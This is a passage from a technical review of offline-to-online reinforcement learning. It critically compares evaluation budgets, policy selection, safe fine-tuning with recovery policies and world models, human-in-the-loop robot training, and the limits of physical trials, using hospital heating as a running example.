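Running a candidate live gives a direct measurement of its return, but few systems can test every candidate. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measure the evaluation budget as the number of policies that engineers run live. They ask how good the best tested policy will be, on average, if engineers pick $b$ of their $N$ candidates at random. With the candidates' returns in rising order, $V_1\le\dots\le V_N$, their estimate is

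$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\Big(\frac{i}{N}\Big)^b-\Big(\frac{i-1}{N}\Big)^b\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $V_i$ is the highest of $b$ random draws. The formula as printed has an extra factor of $1/N$, which looks like a mistake because the bracketed probabilities already add up to 1.

Suppose four policies have returns of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Testing one at random gives an average return of 50. For two tests, the formula gives an average best return of 62.5, but it assumes drawing with replacement, so both draws may pick the same policy. Engineers would test two different policies, which raises the average to 66.7. Testing three different policies gives 75, and testing all four gives 80, so each further test adds less than the one before.

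Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this idea to published results for a simulated hopping robot. The table shows the expected best return for four of the seven methods. When the budget covers every policy, each method's expected best return equals its best score, which is consistent with drawing policies without replacement.

| Method | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 8 tests | All policies tested |
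|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the log | **1,794** | **2,057** | **2,179** | – | – | 2,179 (3 policies) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | **2,391** | **2,832** (30 policies) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12 policies) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12 policies) |

With up to four tests, imitation does better than CQL, with a best return of 2,179 against 2,161. Researchers often report only the best policy, and by that measure CQL would be 30 per cent ahead. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four tests and eight.

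CQL finished ahead partly because it had 30 attempts and imitation had three. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave each method the same number of settings in further experiments on simulated energy management, share trading and industrial control. Imitation was again competitive with CQL and TD3-BC when few live tests were allowed.

Engineers can also use an offline ranking to decide which candidate policies to test. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared three rankings with random picking. None of the rankings was best in every case, and random picking could match them when few live tests were allowed. Ranking candidates by how closely their actions matched the recorded ones often worked reasonably well.

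These budgets understate the testing required, because one "test" means an accurate measurement of a policy, which can take many episodes. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged returns over 100 episodes in their experiments. A hospital with one episode a day would need more than three months to test each candidate that thoroughly.

### Choosing after single episodes

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count episodes instead. They train 20 policies with each method and record many episodes from each policy. To simulate an engineer's choice, they draw eight policies and use a bandit algorithm to divide a fixed number of test episodes among them. Each test returns the result of one recorded episode, picked at random.

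The bandit adds a bonus to each policy's average result, with larger bonuses for policies that have had few tests, and next tests the policy with the highest total. This balances retesting promising policies with retesting those that may have scored poorly by chance. When the tests run out, the engineer takes the policy that seems best, and its true average return is the score for that run. Jackson and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times for each method and dataset.

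They plot the score against the number of episodes but don't say how many episodes are enough. ReBRAC had the best score at some number of episodes on five of the nine datasets and IQL on four, but neither did well on all nine. Three methods that learn a model of the environment did worse than plain imitation on every dataset outside robot locomotion, however many episodes the bandit had.

With some methods, the chosen policy got worse for a while as the number of tests increased. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call *distractor policies*, which have a lower average return than the best candidates but a higher maximum return.

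Suppose a hospital has eight candidate policies. Four are steady and save 90 kilowatt-hours every day. The other four are erratic and save 110 on half of all days and 30 on the rest, so they average 70. If the engineer tests one policy at random and keeps it, it is equally likely to be steady or erratic, and the expected saving is 80. If the engineer tests all eight once and keeps the one that saved the most, the chance that at least one erratic policy saves 110 and looks best is 15 in 16. The expected saving of the chosen policy therefore falls to about 71.

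More test episodes would show that the erratic policies sometimes perform badly. Comparing eight candidates takes at least eight episodes, but the engineer may end up with a worse policy after eight episodes than after one. This dip in performance grew as Jackson and colleagues added candidates, so they advise limiting the number of candidates according to how many test episodes are available.

### Testing and improving from one budget

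A live step spent testing a policy could instead have helped improve it. Bozkurt and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of steps between testing and improvement. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extended the earlier conference paper in July with a simpler forecast, more tasks and larger step budgets. In both papers, the 16 candidates come from four methods (AWAC, IQL, Cal-QL and ReBRAC), each with two batch sizes and two learning rates.

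Let $v_j^i$ be the return of candidate $i$ after $j$ rounds of fine-tuning. With $N$ rounds to spend in total, the aim is to finish with a policy whose return is as close as possible to

$$\max_{i,\;j\le N} v_j^i,$$

the best version that any single candidate would produce if it received the whole budget. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the researchers calculate it afterwards and use it as the score of 100.

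In each round, the method fine-tunes the candidate with the most promising forecast, tests the new version and updates the forecast. It continues with that candidate until another looks more promising. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best test result, which may predate a decline in the candidate's performance.

In the conference paper, the forecast for a candidate's next test result is

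$$\hat v_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\hat v_{t-1}+\beta_2\hat v_{t-2}+\epsilon_t,$$

where the $\beta$ values are fitted to past results and the spread of the error $\epsilon_t$ depends on the size of the previous error. A large recent surprise therefore makes the forecast more uncertain. The method simulates 100 possible futures up to the end of the budget. For each future round it takes the 95th percentile of the simulated results, and the highest of these percentiles is the candidate's optimistic forecast.

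The method initially values each untried candidate at the behaviour policy's return, estimated from the log. If that return is 50 and the current candidate's optimistic forecast falls from 70 to 45, the method moves to an untried candidate. It uses the off-policy estimates only to decide the order in which to try candidates.

The July version fits a straight line to each candidate's recent test results and extends it a few rounds ahead. This gives a forecast $\tilde v^i$ and a measure of its uncertainty $\tilde s^i$. If $v^*$ is the best result so far, the method picks the candidate with the smallest value of

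$$\frac{v^*-\tilde v^i}{\tilde s^i}.$$

Suppose the best result so far is 100. A candidate with a forecast of 90 and an uncertainty of 5 would have to exceed its forecast by twice its uncertainty to reach 100. Another, with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 40, would have to exceed its forecast by only one times its uncertainty, so the method picks it. Every candidate gets one round before these comparisons begin, and this version doesn't use off-policy estimates.

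The conference paper tested the method with 160,000 and 320,000 live steps. Each round used 10,000 steps for learning and 10,000 for testing, so the smaller budget allowed eight rounds, too few to try all 16 candidates. These are the average scores over four seeds:

| Plan | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate with the best off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that candidate with the whole budget | 36.7 | 55.0 |
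| Test all candidates and run the best, without fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive testing and fine-tuning | **85.0** | **82.6** |

Some scores fall with the larger budget because the best achievable return, which defines 100, rises.

Testing alone achieved most of what the adaptive method did. With the larger budget, it scored slightly higher on the two-legged walking robot, at 80.0 to 79.7. Fine-tuning alone did badly partly because it started from an unreliable choice, but it could also make a candidate worse. On a walking-robot log that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, 160,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered the chosen candidate's score from 22.7 to 6.1. Testing alone found a candidate that scored 100, and the adaptive method reached 97.5. The adaptive method tests a candidate only after a round of fine-tuning, so it can never return an unchanged pretrained policy.

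The opposite happened with a log of random behaviour from the hopping robot. The best candidate scored only 3.8, so more testing could not have helped. Fine-tuning alone reached 57.6, and the adaptive method reached 62.1. With the adaptive method, engineers don't need to know in advance which case they are in.

In July, Bozkurt and colleagues used 23 logs from nine simulated environments, including mazes, robot arms and the four walking robots. Each round took 4,000 steps for learning and 1,000 for testing.

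| Plan | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Run the best pretrained candidate | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one randomly chosen candidate | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Adaptive testing and fine-tuning | **76.6** | **82.3** |

Improving a policy mattered far more here than selecting one. The budgets were larger and the candidates were often poor. In the mazes, the average candidate did worse than random actions. The two papers' scores aren't comparable, but together the papers suggest using most of a small budget for testing if at least one candidate is already good.

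With a million steps on the hopping robot, the adaptive method scored 87, compared with 53 for fine-tuning one candidate and 34 for fine-tuning all of them. Dividing the budget equally left each candidate with too few steps to get past a long period without progress. The adaptive method had some of the same trouble on the swimming and four-legged robots, where candidates could go many rounds without improving. Without a useful trend to forecast, it could use up the budget trying one candidate after another.

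Despite the averages, with 750,000 steps, fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate did clearly better than the method on three of the 23 logs. Results on single logs varied a lot between the four seeds, with standard deviations of up to 28 points. Fitting the trend line to a very short run of results lowered the average score by 5.6 points, while using longer runs than the standard one lowered it by less than 2.

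Neither paper compares its method with the obvious alternative of testing every candidate briefly and spending the remaining steps on fine-tuning the winner. The conference paper's results suggest this plan could do well, because brief tests were enough to find good candidates. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the forecasts add.

At 96 decisions a day, a hospital would need more than four and a half years to complete even 160,000 steps, and about seven months for one round of the conference version. The July version's tests are shorter, but 1,000 steps may be only one full-length episode for a walking robot, so an unusually good episode could lead the method to overrate a policy. The experiments reduced this risk by always starting from the same state, which a hospital can't do.

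### The danger of the tests themselves

Budgets of policies, episodes or steps don't measure harm, because a step that freezes a coil counts the same as an uneventful one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that they did not investigate the risks of testing, and that a measure based on the best policy has limited use where risk matters.

Judging a search only by its best result can even favour taking risks. An example in the July paper has three rounds and two options. The safe option produces a policy worth 1 with 90 per cent probability and one worth 0 otherwise. The risky option produces a policy worth 3 or 2 with 10 per cent probability each, and one worth 0 with 80 per cent probability. The best plan starts with the risky option, because using the safe option in the two later rounds would almost certainly produce a policy worth 1. If a policy worth 0 leaves wards cold, that plan has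 an 80 per cent chance of cold wards in the first round.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) accounts for the safety of live tests. Its method, SCOPE, estimates a candidate policy's average result by running a different policy and reweighting the results. Suppose a candidate chooses with equal probability between closing a valve, which saves nothing, and opening it, which saves 100. Its average is 50, but each trial gives either 0 or 100. A test policy that always opens the valve, with each result halved, gives 50 every time, so one trial is enough to find the average.

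That test policy might be more dangerous than the candidate. SCOPE therefore considers only test policies whose expected cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the candidate's, and looks for the one with the least variable results. If opening the valve has a cost of 4 and closing it has none, the candidate's average cost is 2. With $\epsilon=0$, the constraint rules out always opening the valve.

In five simulated robot tasks with $\epsilon=0$, SCOPE incurred 25 to 57 per cent less total cost than running the candidate itself to reach the same accuracy. SCOPE learns its test policy from a log, and that policy can be inaccurate if the log is too small, in which case the paper recommends running the candidate itself. The limit is also relative to the candidate's own cost, so if a candidate fails on 30 per cent of days, the test policy is allowed to fail just as often.

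Testing several candidates can cause more failures than fine-tuning one. Suppose a hospital has ten candidates and 200 days. Nine of them fail on 1 per cent of days and one fails on 30 per cent. Testing each for 20 days produces, on average, $9\times20\times0.01=1.8$ failures from the nine and $20\times0.3=6$ from the other, or 7.8 in total. Suppose the hospital instead spends all 200 days fine-tuning one of the nine. If learning triples its failure rate for the first 50 days and the rate then returns to 1 per cent, the average total is $50\times0.03+150\times0.01=3$.

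The second plan works only if the engineers already know that their candidate is adequate. If they pick one of the ten at random and run it for 200 days regardless, they have a one-in-ten chance of about 60 failures. The expected total is then 8.7 failures, slightly worse than testing all ten. A policy that closely imitates a trusted controller is a better choice than a random one, and the engineers can check it against known dangers without using any live days.

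Testing would also be less harmful if engineers stopped each candidate's trial at its first failure. The expected number of failures would fall from 7.8 to about 2.6, although this rule would probably reject one or two of the nine adequate candidates because of bad luck. The rule also requires a record of failures. A bandit algorithm that receives data only on the energy saved could keep choosing the most dangerous candidate if that candidate also saves the most energy.

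## Experiments on physical robots

A physical robot that fails can break itself or whatever it is handling, and a person often has to fix the problem before training can continue. Researchers who train on hardware therefore tend to prepare by training a predictor of danger on recorded failures, and they let a second policy or a person take over during live learning.

### A recovery policy on a surgical robot

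*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) built an early version of this design from a cost critic and two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy learns to choose the actions that the critic rates as least dangerous, and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Conservative Safety Critics has only one policy and draws more actions from it instead.

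The target for the critic's estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ is

$$c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how far ahead the critic gives warning. In the physical experiment it was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. With an accurate critic, a failure that is certain to happen in five steps has an estimated risk of $0.55^5$, or just over 0.05, so the recovery policy would take over five steps before the failure.

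Before online learning begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on a log of deliberate failures. For the physical experiment, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them in a failed state. The log needs no successful attempts at the task.

The task policy must learn which of its proposed actions trigger a takeover, so when the recovery policy takes over, the training data pair the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery policy's action. When the researchers recorded the recovery policy's action instead of the proposed one, the task policy kept proposing the same dangerous actions and rarely completed the task.

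In six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next-best method. Four of the five safe methods compared used the same pretrained critic, so the advantage over those four came from how Recovery RL used it. In a task where an arm had to pull one block from a group without toppling the others, results were much worse without pretraining, but only somewhat worse when the critic and recovery policy were frozen after pretraining. Pretraining on a log of 1,000 steps worked about as well as pretraining on one of 20,000.

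The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. The robot had to use a small camera image to bring the tip of one arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per failure as the next-best method.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control at each failure. In the simulated block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95 per cent of failures, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. On the physical robot, the recovery policy wasn't active in any of the failures, because the critic had missed the danger each time. The researchers suggest that the critic could trigger a call to a human supervisor where recovery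 is hard to learn, but on this robot it would not have done so before any of the failures.

Most of the task policies in these experiments started untrained. The results therefore show the value of learning about danger from logged data, but they don't show what happens to a policy that can already do its task when it begins learning online.

### Looking a few steps ahead

*Failure-Aware RL*, published in January 2026, presents FARL, a method that starts with a pretrained task policy. FARL aims to prevent failures that need human help, such as spilling water, breaking glass or pushing an object out of the robot's reach.

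Offline training uses three sets of demonstrations. The task policy learns from demonstrations of the task, first by imitation and then by offline reinforcement learning. The recovery policy learns the same way from demonstrations of how to get out of trouble. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens after an action, learns from the task demonstrations and from demonstrations that end in failure.

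When the task policy proposes an action, the world model imagines the next $H$ steps, with the task policy choosing each later action. The predicted failure cost is

$$C_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\;\hat c(z_{t+i},a_{t+i}),$$

where $z$ is the model's compressed description of the situation and $\hat c$ is its prediction of failure at that step. If the model predicts 0 now, 0.1 at the next step and 0.6 at the one after, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, the total is $0.09+0.486$, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the recovery policy would act instead.

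Only the task policy keeps learning online. The researchers froze the world model and the recovery policy because they had few examples of failure to train them on, and they found that freezing the recovery policy made exploration safer. FARL also differs from Recovery RL in that, after a takeover, it trains the task policy on the action that the recovery policy took.

Because the safeguards are frozen, the model's predictions may get worse as the task policy changes. In the simulated tests, the failure examples came from the pretrained policy with random noise added to its actions, so they resembled the mistakes it was likely to make early in live learning. Later, the policy may reach situations that neither the demonstrations nor the noise covered.

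### Hundreds of failures in simulation

The researchers built FailureBench, a set of four tasks for a simulated arm, to test FARL. The arm had to push a puck without losing it over an edge, hit a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds, push a fragile object around a wall, and push an object past a fragile vase. Each method trained online for a million steps. On average, FARL had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4, the offline-to-online method it builds on, which has no protection against failure. FARL's final returns were similar or higher.

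The table shows the average number of failed episodes for FARL and two altered versions. One replaced the world model with a cost critic like Recovery RL's. The other kept the world model but, instead of using a recovery policy, searched for a safe action by simulating many possible action sequences.

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
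| Push within bounds | **951** | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | **879** | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | **3,393** | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | **1,915** | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts of the method helped most in the soccer task, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot touches it. In the vase task, the number of failures varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance.

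Even the best column contains between 879 and 3,393 failures per task. A reduction from several thousand failures to about two thousand would not reassure an operator if a single failure could break the only object they have. The counts also leave out failures in the world model's training data, which contained 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps per task.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with three standard safe learning methods, and the policies lost most of their pretrained skill. In the first task, the best of the three methods reached a final return of 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. These low returns suggest that a constraint designed for learning from scratch can be a poor way to protect a policy that already works. However, the comparison includes only returns, and the three methods may have caused few failures, because a robot that no longer pushes the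 puck will not push it over the edge.

### Fifty episodes on a real arm

The researchers used a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, on three tasks. The arm had to push an object around a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and knock a ball towards a target on uneven artificial turf. For each task, they controlled the arm remotely to record 40 to 80 demonstrations of each of the three types, which took 30 to 60 minutes in total. Each method then trained live for 50 episodes per task.

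FARL reduced failures by 73.1 per cent compared with Uni-O4. This figure counts failed state–action pairs, not failed episodes. The robot made about five decisions a second, so an object that stayed against the wall for two seconds could count as ten failures. Some of the reduction may therefore come from shorter failures rather than fewer failures.

The abstract also reports an 11.3 per cent improvement in performance. This matches FARL's average gain over its own starting point, and Uni-O4 gained more by the same measure.

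| Task | Uni-O4, before and after | Gain | FARL, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → **369** | 7.5% | 350 → 364 | 3.9% |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 17.4% | 321 → **385** | 19.6% |
| Soccer on turf | 513 → 616 | 20.1% | 579 → **639** | 10.4% |
| Average gain | | **15.0%** | | 11.3% |

FARL finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the wall task. It already led on those two tasks, by 59 and 66 points, before online fine-tuning began. The recovery policy may have improved its initial returns, or the lead may have been due to chance, because returns before fine-tuning had standard deviations of 120 to 150. The trials support the claim that FARL prevented many failures with little or no loss of performance, but they don't show that it learns faster.

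Demonstrating failures can also cause damage. To teach the world model what failure looks like, an operator drove the arm into failure 40 to 80 times per task. The training that followed lasted 50 episodes, so at most 50 could fail. If a staged failure did as much damage as an accidental one, FARL could cause more damage than it prevented in a single training run. The method makes sense when engineers can stage failures without much damage, or when they can reuse the world model for many runs. Staged failures did little damage in these trials because the object was not actually fragile, and the researchers only treated it as if it were. A hospital could not burst 40 heating coils to produce a training set, so it would need a simulator or a test rig.

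### The argument that safety also improves learning

The paper supports its results with a theorem. It compares the improvement in expected return, $\Delta J$, with and without the recovery policy:

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\;\ge\;\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}]\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action. If this is 0.1, safe actions are better by $\delta=2$ and the recovery policy fails 5 per cent of the time, the added benefit is $0.1\times2\times0.95=0.19$, minus an error term that grows with the recovery policy's failure rate.

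The theorem rests on three assumptions. The task policy must sometimes propose risky actions, which is easy to accept. The recovery policy must choose a safe action with probability at least $1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ in every state, which can't hold once a ball is rolling out of bounds faster than the arm can follow. The average advantage of safe actions must be at least $\delta$ higher than that of risky ones.

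This last assumption already includes most of what the proof sketch concludes. It is plausible for a robot that loses the rest of its reward when it drops the object, but it fails when unsafe actions earn more reward than safe ones. For example, if a hospital's heating controller were rewarded only for saving energy, it would earn the most by turning off the heating. The proof sketch also assumes that the recovery policy's actions are at least as useful as the average safe action. A recovery policy that only stopped the arm could be safe in every state and still hinder learning.

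The theorem is about return and does not bound the number of failures, so it would also be consistent with a much smaller reduction in failures from FARL.

### New obstacles for a pretrained policy

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) studied a robot that meets obstacles absent from its recorded data. It also uses a world model, but trains the policy inside it. Starting from recorded camera images, the model generates short imagined sequences with predicted rewards and costs.

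Offline training imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$w=u\,e^{\beta_1A_r}+(1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2A_c},$$

where $u$ is the estimated probability that the policy will avoid every violation from that state onwards. $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the action's advantages in reward and in cost, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strongly they count. When $u$ is close to 1, the policy imitates the actions that earned the most. When $u$ is close to 0, it imitates those that cost the least. In the hospital, such a policy would look for energy savings on an ordinary day and concentrate on warming the building when a coil was close to freezing.

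During the online phase, FOSP uses policy expansion to choose between the actions of the pretrained policy and those of a new policy. The original version of policy expansion compared only the actions' estimated rewards, but FOSP subtracts each action's estimated cost from its estimated reward.

In five simulated navigation tasks, the average cost per episode fell from 7.6 after offline training to 0.5 after 500,000 live steps, while the average reward rose from 11.1 to 16.2. After the first 20,000 steps, cost had fallen in four tasks but more than doubled in the fifth, from 1.5 to 3.4, and reward had dipped slightly in three tasks. Cost in the fifth task was still 2.7 after 50,000 steps and reached 0.3 only after 100,000.

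In simulation, when Cao and colleagues trained only on recordings of safe behaviour, the policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraints. The recordings contained no costs, so the world model predicted none anywhere. Training only on recordings of unsafe behaviour made the policy too cautious to do the task. A mixture worked best, and adding random behaviour to either kind of recording helped. The log of a well-run hospital controller would resemble the safe-only recordings.

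On a Franka arm, the task was to reach a target inside a square of 25 by 25 centimetres without touching obstacles. The offline log held 200 demonstrations, 50 of which included a collision. Cao and colleagues then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and fine-tuned the policy with 40 updates. The paper gives percentages of 20 tests, which correspond to these counts:

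| New task | Collisions before / during / after | Targets reached before / during / after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 8 / 4 | 8 / 9 / 13 |
| 2 | 10 / 9 / 6 | 6 / 7 / 12 |
| 3 | 12 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 10 |
| All 60 tests | 32 / 25 / **14** | 18 / 24 / **35** |

The middle figure in each group covers the period when the robot was still learning, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to safe exploration. The robot collided less often and succeeded more often during fine-tuning than before it, and there is no sign of an early drop in performance.

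The collision counts are small, however. On the first task, collisions fell from 10 to 4 in 20 tests, and two equally dangerous policies would differ by that much about one time in ten. Across all three tasks, the fall from 32 collisions to 14 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The fall from 32 to 25 during fine-tuning could be due to chance, and is compatible with either a real improvement or a slight increase in danger.

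The pretrained policy collided in more than half of the tests, so its success rate had little room to fall, as with the weak policies in the ANCHOR experiments. After fine-tuning, it still collided in almost a quarter of the tests, whereas the cost in the simulations was near zero. Cao and colleagues also expect the robot to fail if the obstacles and the target swap colours, because it would probably mistake one for the other.

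### People who take over

Many laboratories protect a learning robot by having a person watch it. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the operator takes control when the robot gets into difficulty, corrects it and hands control back. The learning algorithm uses the corrections as training data. The operator replaces the recovery policy and understands which objects are fragile, but has to pay attention throughout training.

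In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a UR7e arm on five tasks (picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel) and measured how much help it needed. With HIL-SERL, an established human-in-the-loop method, the operator controlled 34.3 per cent of training steps overall and 49.8 per cent for towel folding. A robot that learns with few failures under these conditions has not learned safely on its own, because the operator controlled about a third of the steps.

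Their method takes over some of this work from the operator. It watches for lack of progress. A pretrained network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1, and the method computes

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big(\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the expected progress per step. With the paper's settings ($K=8$, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\gamma_r=0.9$), a robot stuck at $V=0.3$ has $R_t\approx0.02$, while one that advances by 0.01 per step from a similar position has about −0.02. A second network predicts $R_t$, and the method intervenes when the prediction is zero or more. It looks up a similar situation in a memory of earlier episodes, takes a more advanced state from the same episode as a goal, and uses a recovery policy to move towards it.

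| Method | Steps under human control | Final success in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | – | 54 |
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81 |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 24.6% | 77 |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | **14.6%** | **88** |

Human control fell by 57 per cent compared with HIL-SERL alone, with reductions on all five tasks. Successes rose from 81 to 88 in 100 tests per method, a relative increase that the paper describes as an 8.6 per cent improvement. With that number of tests, a gap of seven successes could easily be due to chance.

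The row for failure prediction is a weak test of FARL because Deng and colleagues replaced FARL's world model with an image classifier that used two recent frames from each of two cameras. The classifier was poor at detecting failures, especially in the memory-module task, where a badly seated module looks almost the same as a properly seated one. A world model that predicts several steps ahead might have done better.

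A robot can need less human control without becoming safer. An operator who spends 30 seconds straightening a towel adds more human-controlled steps than one who takes half a second to stop the arm from hitting a table. Automating corrections like the one to the towel would greatly reduce the share of human-controlled steps but leave the number of dangerous moments unchanged. UniIntervene's trigger responds to stalled progress, so it would not activate if a robot were advancing quickly towards its goal but about to break something. Deng and colleagues therefore keep the operator, and say that human supervision remains important for rare or unsafe failures.

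The memory held 120 to 240 recovery targets per task, which the researchers selected from thousands of recorded segments. A robot starting an entirely new task would have no such memory, so the operator would probably have to do more of the work at first.

### Fine-tuning without corrections

In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) try to eliminate human corrections. They fine-tune vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitation, so their performance depends on the quality of the demonstrations.

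Like Nakamoto and colleagues, the paper attributes the early drop in performance to a critic whose estimates are too low, and it begins with their method, Cal-QL. The pretrained policy then collects a small batch of live episodes before the online phase. Unlike warm-start RL, FORCE keeps the logged data and continues conservative training on it together with the new episodes. This is meant to give the critic reliable estimates for the states the policy visits, before the online phase changes the policy. The idea draws on RL-100, a 2025 method that alternates between offline training and collecting new data.

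During online learning, half of each batch comes from demonstrations and successful episodes, and half from everything the robot has tried. For each state in the second half, the method draws several new actions from the policy, and the critic scores them. If their average score exceeds the recorded action's score, the policy imitates the new actions that score at or above that average. For example, if the recorded action scores 5 and three new ones score 4, 6 and 8, the policy imitates the last two and gives more weight to the 8. If the recorded action scores 7, the policy imitates that action instead.

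This filter keeps poor exploratory actions from becoming training targets, but it doesn't keep the robot from trying them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the imitated actions are at least as good as the policy's average, but they assume an accurate critic. If the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the filter can select that action as a training target.

Across simulated and physical tasks, they report that success rates rose by 79 percentage points, that the method outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods by 10 per cent, and that training was 32.5 per cent faster. They also report a smaller initial drop in performance and no human intervention. These are measures of success and speed, and a robot can learn without corrections and still collide with things. "No human intervention" here means that people didn't supply the training signal, so someone may still need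 to stand near the emergency stop.

### What a few dozen episodes can establish

Physical trials are long enough to detect large differences between methods but much too short to show that failures are rare. If a robot completes 50 episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After only 20 such episodes, the rate could be as high as 14 per cent. To show that failures occur in fewer than one episode in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 episodes in a row without one. A hospital running one episode a day would take more than eight years to complete them.

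That calculation assumes a fixed policy, but a policy changes as it learns. Engineers could freeze the final policy and test its safety, but that would not measure how safe the robot was during learning.

Recovery RL tested each method in only three physical runs, and the simulated cart experiments of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues showed that safety can vary a lot between random seeds. Three runs are enough to reveal a method that usually fails. But if a method fails badly one time in five and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no bad failure in three runs is $0.8^3$, or about 51 per cent.

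Supervision changes what these experiments measure. People choose the starting positions, decide what counts as a failure, and clear up afterwards so that the next episode begins from a good state. They also replace real hazards with harmless substitutes, such as an object they agree to call fragile. In a second experiment on the surgical robot, the forbidden area was an invisible zone in the middle of an empty workspace. These precautions are sensible and let researchers count mistakes that would otherwise be too expensive to make, but they leave out damage that accumulates, such as a slightly bent joint that makes the next failure more likely.

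The tasks suit methods that predict only a short way ahead. A collision or a ball crossing a line is visible to a camera and happens within seconds of the action that caused it. FARL's predictor covers only the next few steps, which is enough for a puck near the edge of a table. In a hospital, by contrast, a valve setting chosen at 8 p.m. may freeze a coil at 4 a.m., 32 decisions later, and sensors may not record the damage until the coil thaws.

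Within those limits, hardware experiments can reveal problems that don't appear in simulation. On the surgical robot, a critic missed every failure when given real camera images, although the same kind of critic had recognised most failures in the simulated block task. Three runs were enough to find this problem because it required examining how each failure happened, not estimating how often failures occur.

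## Reports from working systems

Few operators have let a policy learn while it controls a cooling plant in an occupied building, because the plant has to keep running, whereas laboratory staff can stop a robot between episodes and clear up after it. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), which covers electricity networks and buildings, Su, Wu and colleagues found that training in real environments is relatively rare and mostly limited to low-risk settings such as building energy management. Work on power grids mainly uses simulators, partly because some safe learning methods do not reliably enforce their constraints early in training.

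### Two buildings with daily retraining

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building management systems. One was at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both, the existing controller followed hand-written rules for switching equipment on and off and setting target temperatures and flow rates. The learning agent, BCOOLER, made most of these decisions instead, every five minutes, to reduce energy use.

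Offline training began with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. That controller always responded the same way to the same conditions, so many of its settings hardly varied. The neural networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant and often ignored the actions. Their predictions looked accurate on the log but were little use for choosing between actions.

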